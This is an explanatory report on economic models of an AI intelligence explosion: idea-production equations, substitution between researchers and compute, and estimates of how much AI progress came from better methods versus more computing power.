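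In Whitfill and Wu's model, the plausibility of a software intelligence explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, an explosion depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could start one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

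### Can wages and chip prices reveal the answer?

The second estimate has a serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it is constant in their data. The estimate therefore depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices when training compute is held fixed, and they barely did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed over time.

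The ratio of a third as much computing for research as for training is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, and notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates "training" from "research". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this spending went to training the released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If everything else counts as research, OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on research as on training its released models.

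A constant error of this kind wouldn't change the slope, because it would move every point up by the same amount. But the slope would change if the ratio drifted over ten years, and nobody has published the figures needed to check. Several of the other numbers are also rough. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

The first estimate is less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325. Using only the data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could be above or below 1.

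Better data of the same kind might not be enough. Economists can estimate an elasticity from prices only if the prices change for reasons unrelated to how useful the inputs are. Suppose researchers learn to make good use of more chips. Companies will offer them higher wages and also buy more chips for each of them, so it will look as if they are replacing expensive people with cheap computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using only the differences in AI wages that come from differences in local wages for skilled workers. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But in places with many AI companies, the AI boom may push up local wages.

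Another difficulty is that chips got cheaper, wages rose and models grew during the same decade, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 separate experiments would. Companies also learned during this period that larger models reliably perform better, which would have led them to buy more computing per researcher even if prices had stayed the same.

So we can't tell from the study whether σ is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. The more useful result is that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models, which researchers can test directly.

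Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give their teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. However, doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 41% if the ceiling on gains from labour alone were 1,024, and by 37% if it were 4, so managers' estimates would have to be precise enough to tell these apart. Varying the labour a hundredfold would work better, because progress would be 7.7 times as fast with the higher ceiling and 3.3 times as fast with the lower one. No company can hire that many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents. Until someone does this, outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose, and even at Anthropic the importance of experiment compute is in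 dispute.

More chips wouldn't remove every delay, either, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time to run. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

### What counts as "smarter" in these models

The L in the formula is the amount of labour. A researcher who does twice as much in a day counts as two researchers, and a smarter one counts as however many ordinary researchers would do the same work. This is reasonable for writing code or checking results, but less so for having an idea that no ordinary researcher would ever have. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Comparing better researchers with more researchers requires a separate model. *Efficiency vs Capability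 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers one but leaves out experiment compute.

Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, a company would need a hundred times as many median researchers to get the same speedup. With a ρ of −0.5, no number of them would be enough, because the ceiling is a fourfold speedup. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, either the ceiling is fairly high or ability does something that extra workers can't.

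Research taste, or skill in choosing which questions and experiments to pursue, might raise the ceiling. Suppose a researcher with better taste learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two. This is equivalent to the company running twice as many experiments, so the improvement belongs in K rather than L. Since the ceiling is proportional to K, it doubles from 32 to 64. Counting the same researcher as extra labour would leave the ceiling at 32.

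Whitfill and Wu's second model can represent part of this through the constant in its count of experiments, which measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. The constant is 1,000 if they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size. But the model keeps it fixed, so AI systems never become better than people at learning from small experiments. Such an improvement is one of the main ways greater intelligence could get around a shortage of chips.

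Better taste in choosing experiments also has limits. If nine in ten experiments today are useless, a researcher with perfect taste could skip those nine and get ten times as much from the same chips. Any further gain would require learning more from each remaining experiment or making it smaller. A company may still need at least one full-sized run to confirm that a method works in its largest model.

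## Smarter researchers or more of them: economic models of an intelligence explosion

Whether a software intelligence explosion takes off or dies away depends partly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists already had a way to calculate this, because they have long studied how growing numbers of human researchers cope with ever harder problems.

### The idea-production equation

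Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how fast it rises. In AI research, A usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, so it doubles when a model can do the same work with half the computation. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

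The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, this rate halves every time A doubles, unless the number of researchers grows.

AI changes the calculation because A can now increase L. If a fixed stock of chips, C, runs all the researchers, then doubling their efficiency doubles the number that the chips can run. So L = CA, and the growth rate becomes

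δC^λ A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to software research, or r. Software doubles r times when cumulative research doubles, and r must be above 1 for an explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The chips can run only one researcher at first, but its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The value of r is about 0.6 in the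 first case and 1.7 in the second.

Empirical estimates of r are close to the dividing line of 1. Forethought cites Epoch AI figures of 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 for the latter. Progress could still be fast with r below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further.

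### One Radford or a crowd of students

L is a single total that counts a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones, as the formula for labour and compute does. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, according to the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. If Radford were worth 1,000 students, 1,001 would be enough. The exponent λ doesn't change this, because it applies to the total, whoever is in it.

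AI forecasters often make the same assumption when they count better AI systems as more AI systems. Forethought counts a capability improvement as a "doubling" of software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This assumes that some number of the old systems could have produced the same output.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also starts with the number of AI systems, estimating that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends. Each year, the number of chips available for running AI grows 2.5-fold, and each chip can run ten times as many systems of a given ability. The paper argues that this estimate is probably too low, because developers could instead run fewer but smarter systems, which often contribute far more than doubling the number of old ones would. People differ only modestly in brain size and years of education,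 yet in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

One of its examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. This was only one game, and the crowd may have lost partly because voting is a poor way to combine so much analysis.

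### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single total with a list of tasks that all contribute to AI research. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. People do the remaining tasks, and the numbers of people and chips are fixed.

The tasks are complements, so falling behind on some of them holds up the whole project. Nobody has measured their elasticity of substitution for AI research, so he uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's model of automation.

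Two limits follow. Call the human workforce L and the AI workforce X, counting X as the number of people who would do the same work on the automated tasks. Total research can't exceed

L + X,

because that is all the labour there is. It also can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is capability and σ is the elasticity. This is how much research the project would produce if AI labour were unlimited and people remained the only bottleneck. The table gives the model's results for total research, as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

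| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing its labour from ten times the human workforce to a thousand times adds very little. But if AI labour stays at ten times the human workforce, raising its capability from 90% to 99% of tasks adds nothing, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to keep improving fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

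Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

A 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The project runs short of AI labour if the efficiency condition fails, and short of people if the capability condition fails.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) divides the problem in a similar way for research in general, from cancer treatments to software. In his model, AI's effect on research progress depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how severe the bottlenecks are.

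### What recent progress implies

Nobody can observe these exponents directly, but Tadepalli shows that each condition can be rewritten as a ratio of growth rates. For efficiency, it is the growth of AI's output per unit of compute divided by the growth of the research workforce:

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

At these continuously compounded annual rates, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the leading companies' staff grows to 2.4 times its size. Each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the loop going.

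Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. In January 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software rather than more compute.

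He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. From the times that skilled people took on METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The corresponding exponent is 1.31, so the capability ratio is

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

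That looks well above 1, though the exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52, which would reduce r_C to about 1.4. Extrapolating from test tasks to research is a bigger leap, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try and whether the result means anything.

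The efficiency ratio is even less certain. The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17, so r_E could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4, depending on which estimate is right.

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, and other reasonable ranges would give a different one, so, as he says, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

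But "efficiency" has an unusual meaning here. If an AI starts writing better code with the same amount of compute, Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency, since he treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute. The problem of Radford and the students therefore arises again within each task. It matters most for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a crowd of adequate researchers may never have the right idea. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, so the weak effect of efficiency in the model isn't evidence that the quality of research matters less than the amount of compute it takes.

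The model also counts only inference compute, not the compute used for training and experiments. Tadepalli mentions that including experiment compute in the research input would raise that input's growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15. This would lower r_E to 0.8, which is too low for an intelligence explosion.

### How many copies is a better model worth?

Cunningham and colleagues don't list tasks, but they do put an exchange rate on quality and quantity. They write effective AI labour as

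C^γ K,

where K is the amount of inference compute, C is capability and γ is the return to capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI benchmarks, and estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a model one point higher on the index is worth running 16–35% more copies of the old one. Ten points would be worth between 4 and 20 times as many copies. The estimate is rough, because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, but it is one of the few attempts to put a number on how many ordinary minds a better one replaces.

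Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much model improvements would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate by itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself on recent trends, those 4.5 points must also double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, but they think it has been rising.

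Their exchange rate makes 15% look difficult to reach through AI labour alone. In their model, the gain per point is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even if γ is 0.3, more than half of research spending would have to go to running them. If γ is 0.15, spending the entire budget on them would fall just short of 15%.

However, a smarter AI could also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that each 4.6-point rise in the index doubles the progress AI gets from the same amount of experiment compute. If AI chose every experiment at a company that spent two-thirds of its research budget on experiments and the rest on AI researchers, each one-point rise would add 15–20% to progress. About 10% would come from better taste and another 5–10% from better labour.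 This calculation is only rough, but it suggests that taste could determine whether an intelligence explosion happens or fizzles out.

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI would improve after it takes over programming, is also sensitive to taste. With an earlier assumption of about 8 points per doubling, 51% of its simulations produced a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone keeps accelerating progress. With *TasteVal*'s estimate, 88% did. These percentages are also shares of simulations rather than probabilities, and the simulations assume that the trend in taste continues for systems much better than any that exist now.

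Progress in other fields and a growing economy that can pay for more research could also speed up AI progress. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both effects. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This is no longer a software intelligence explosion, because the growing economy also pays for more chips.

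### An explosion of labour

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that most of these models aren't about intelligence. When A is the efficiency of an AI that already does research as well as a person, doubling A gives the company twice as many researchers without making any of them smarter. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful. Nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

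He also questions how easily the models reach infinity. The standard equation can be simplified to Ȧ = kA^r, where r now means the exponent on A rather than the returns to research. If this exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date, so the graph has a vertical asymptote. But other equations lie in between, such as

Ȧ = A log A.

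If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth eventually exceeds any exponential, but A remains finite at all times. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because researchers learn a little from each other's work.

The more important problem is that AI doesn't improve continuously. Researchers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. Suppose it is always six months and each round squares the AI's ability. Starting from 2, ability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. It grows very quickly, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds.

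Suppose ability rises by only one unit each round, but each round takes half as long as the one before. If the rounds take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, infinitely many of them fit into a year, and ability becomes infinite. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Yudkowsky's example of computers that become infinitely fast after 36 months meets both conditions.

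Generation times probably can't shrink to nearly zero. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs, which is reasonable up to a point. A company that halves the computing needed to train a model can train it in half the time. But it could instead train a smarter model in the same time as before, so making AI smarter competes with shortening the next generation.

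If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks growth might speed up as AI takes over from people, then settle into a faster exponential before levelling off. This could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Ord's analysis also makes it harder to trust a calibration based on a few years of data. The condition for an asymptote concerns the whole future path, so knowing whether returns are above or below 1 today isn't enough to tell whether an explosion will happen. The shape of past progress can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points, but ratings are a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

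The time horizon has a similar weakness. It would become infinite if an AI could do the kind of task METR uses with perfect reliability, even if the AI still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new examples. Tadepalli's capability ratio is based on this measure, so a high value may partly reflect growing reliability at work that is easy to specify.

### How many researchers can work at once?

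The standard equation also puts no limit on how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. If λ is 0.5, going 1,000 times as fast takes a million times as many researchers, which is expensive but which the equation allows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

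Trammell proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets many researchers divide their work, share results and combine them. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but AI could reverse this by making them abundant.

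The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the earlier models still apply. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves even more slowly than that technology, automating research might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

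If a project needs 20 experiments, each of which takes three days and depends on the one before, a million researchers would still need at least 60 days to finish it. One researcher who saw how to skip half the experiments would need only 30. Faster chips would also help, but the standard equation can't represent the advantage that intelligence has over numbers here.

Coordination may be easier for AI, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A team of AI systems is currently less diverse than a human team of the same size, though he expects developers to be able to change this.

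Researchers have barely studied these constraints, so nobody knows how tight they are. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. If a thousand agents do little better than a hundred, researchers could then test whether better coordination software helps. The same experiment could compare a large group of weaker agents with a small group of stronger ones, which would test the Radford example directly.

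### Level, improvement and number

In the standard equation, the level of intelligence matters only at the point when AI becomes good enough to replace the researchers. After that, the outcome depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can begin even before that point, while people still do some of the tasks. Both therefore fit the enhancement reading of the claim better than the level reading.

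But this result partly follows from the economists' assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that every doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. If AI suddenly became able to choose research directions well, the human bottleneck could disappear all at once, much as Good expected. If AI never learned to do this, the human bottleneck would still limit progress, even with an enormous AI workforce.

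Having many AI researchers is also necessary, at least for a labour explosion on a fixed stock of chips. An AI that can do every research task but is too expensive to run more than a few copies won't transform a large company's research, unless each copy can do things that the company's people can't. The case for intelligence as the critical factor is strongest in that exception, which these models represent least well. They can treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but they can't show whether any number of ordinary researchers could do what the better one does.

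## How much of AI progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Any forecast of a software intelligence explosion needs a figure for how fast AI methods are improving, which researchers get from existing models. They choose a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and estimate how much less training compute it takes to reach that level each year.

Suppose a company needed 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score in 2023, and methods become three times as efficient every year. The same score would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, 9 × 10²³ in 2025 and 3 × 10²³ in 2026. If the company still used 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026, its model would be as good as one made with 2023 methods and 27 times as many operations. Researchers call this larger number of operations effective compute.

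In practice companies buy more computing as well. If this one also quadruples its training compute every year, compute grows 64-fold in three years while efficiency grows 27-fold, so effective compute grows

64 × 27 = 1,728-fold.

Computing power and better methods multiply each other's effects, so researchers compare logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. By this measure, better methods contributed 44% and computing power 56%.

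Better methods include better training data as well as better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, both reduce the compute a model needs, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer.

### The older case for compute

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Massive search did this in chess, and search combined with learning did it in Go. The lesson was bitter because researchers had put so much of their cleverness into the programs that lost.

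Sutton argued that the best methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Methods still matter in his view, since somebody had to invent search and learning. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts more weight on hardware. Many of the basic ideas in AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the resources to use them, so a shortage of algorithms probably wasn't what held the field back.

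Scaling laws gave this view some numbers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's average error falls smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly as

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11%. Companies could now predict roughly what a larger model would achieve before paying for it.

The standard estimate of how much methods contributed comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded in 2024 that pretraining had become about 22,000 times as efficient. People usually quote this as a threefold gain per year, though spread evenly over eleven years it is closer to 2.5-fold. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*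 (2025). On a logarithmic scale, methods therefore account for 38% of the combined gain and compute for 62%.

This estimate assumes that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, a weakness that one of its authors concedes in Epoch AI's overview. If the companies with the most computing power also had the best methods, it is hard to tell from the statistics which of the two made their models better. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

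### Six times a year, or sixty?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem by first measuring what compute does on its own. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

In this model, k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's openly available models. Each generation includes several sizes of model built with the same methods, so differences in score within a generation should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

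Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much, so methods became about six times as efficient each year. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year in total, which gives methods slightly more than half of the credit.

However, the answer depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. The second generation gives a yearly factor of 4 and the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. If compute seems to help less, more of the progress is attributed to methods under the formula. The central estimate rises to 9 if we look at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones.

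MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and the later models that did so with less training compute than any before them. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the median line shows the requirement falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives a factor of about 60.

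One critic objected that two models accounted for the result, the largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient competitor would then look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, scored in the same band and seems to have used far less computing power, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. However, leaving out both models lowered the weighted average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result but still considered the method unreliable, because the individual lines gave improvements of anywhere from 2 to 30,000 times a year.

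A more important problem is that matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. A company can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), and the calculation then leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Newer models also do more of their reasoning during inference, which isn't included in training compute. The high estimates help predict how soon an advanced ability will take little compute to reproduce, but they probably exaggerate how fast a leading company could improve its best model with a fixed stock of chips.

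Lower estimates come from counting inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from a well-tuned transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer | 1.3 times |
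| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper | Capability of the best models | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Models catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The differences matter for the economic models because the returns to software research, r, are proportional to the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, that rate is 2.1 times as high (ln 10 / ln 3), so an estimate of 0.8 for r would become 1.7, well above the dividing line of 1.

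### A few inventions that work better at scale

The higher estimates are hard to explain with known inventions. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI points out that the two models have fairly similar designs.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most parts had less than a twofold effect. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual effects gives a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold.

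So they trained models of both types at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a fairly easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated this to about 77 times at the amount of compute companies used in 2017.

A second improvement, a better balance between model size and training text, also helped more at larger scales. The 2020 scaling laws implied that a company with 100 times the compute should make its model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers developing the Chinchilla model found that both should grow tenfold. The two approaches work about equally well for small models, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow.

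By 2023, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe a factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of only about 2.6. The first two therefore made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

When a method's advantage grows with scale, increasing compute can look like continuous invention. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the transformer's advantage at about 6 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times at 10¹⁷, which is slightly more than a doubling for each tenfold increase in compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, an advantage that doubles with each tenfold increase grows by about 50% a year, even without new ideas. Researchers see efficiency rise this way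 if they use the LSTM as the baseline, but not if they use the transformer.

These results rely heavily on extrapolation from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of the 10²³ to which the results are extrapolated. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 recipe. The totals also leave out gains from better data, which may be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency slightly less than doubled each year, which is also well below most estimates for large models.

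If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, their result counts against Hanson's view that progress consists of thousands of small insights, at least for the design of language models. The transformer alone was worth more than all the other ideas they studied combined, but most of its value appeared only because companies kept buying more computing power. A brilliant research team with a fixed stock of chips would get the idea, but its value would not grow.

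This is why Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods make an explosion less likely. He thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their latest methods with those of a few months earlier, at about the same scale. That comparison doesn't include the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. The companies haven't published the measurements that would confirm this.

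### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Jared Kaplan's scaling laws helped make the case for compute. In December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

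Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from there, a comparable model in 2026 would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁷. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. Although this compares models from two companies, it makes it hard to argue that ever-larger training runs explain most of the recent improvement.

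The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out there that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. The disclosure shows that a company can advance the frontier with a fairly modest training run, but not that the best model came from one.

Kaplan went further, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thought a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. Yet he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, the final training run is only a small part of the spending. The rest pays for work such as experiments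 and generating training data, and some of this work helps a company find methods that make the final run need less compute.

### When compute pays for the methods

Dividing past progress between computing power and methods doesn't show which of them caused it, because a better method counts as progress in methods even if the company needed computing power to run the ten thousand experiments that found it.

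Some methods take more computing power to discover than others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that need many operations in total, because researchers have to train big models to test them, from those that need many chips for a short time, such as a better way of splitting a model across thousands of chips. Other ideas need few operations and few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some improvements already help small models, and argues that hardware restrictions are unlikely to stop these. But it also argues that improvements whose benefits depend on scale often produce the largest gains, and that hardware restrictions could slow those considerably.

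Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the idea that compute pays for methods to its limit. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. Methods improve according to the same equation that economists use for ideas, except that experiment compute, E, replaces the researchers:

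Ȧ ∝ E^λ A^(1−β).

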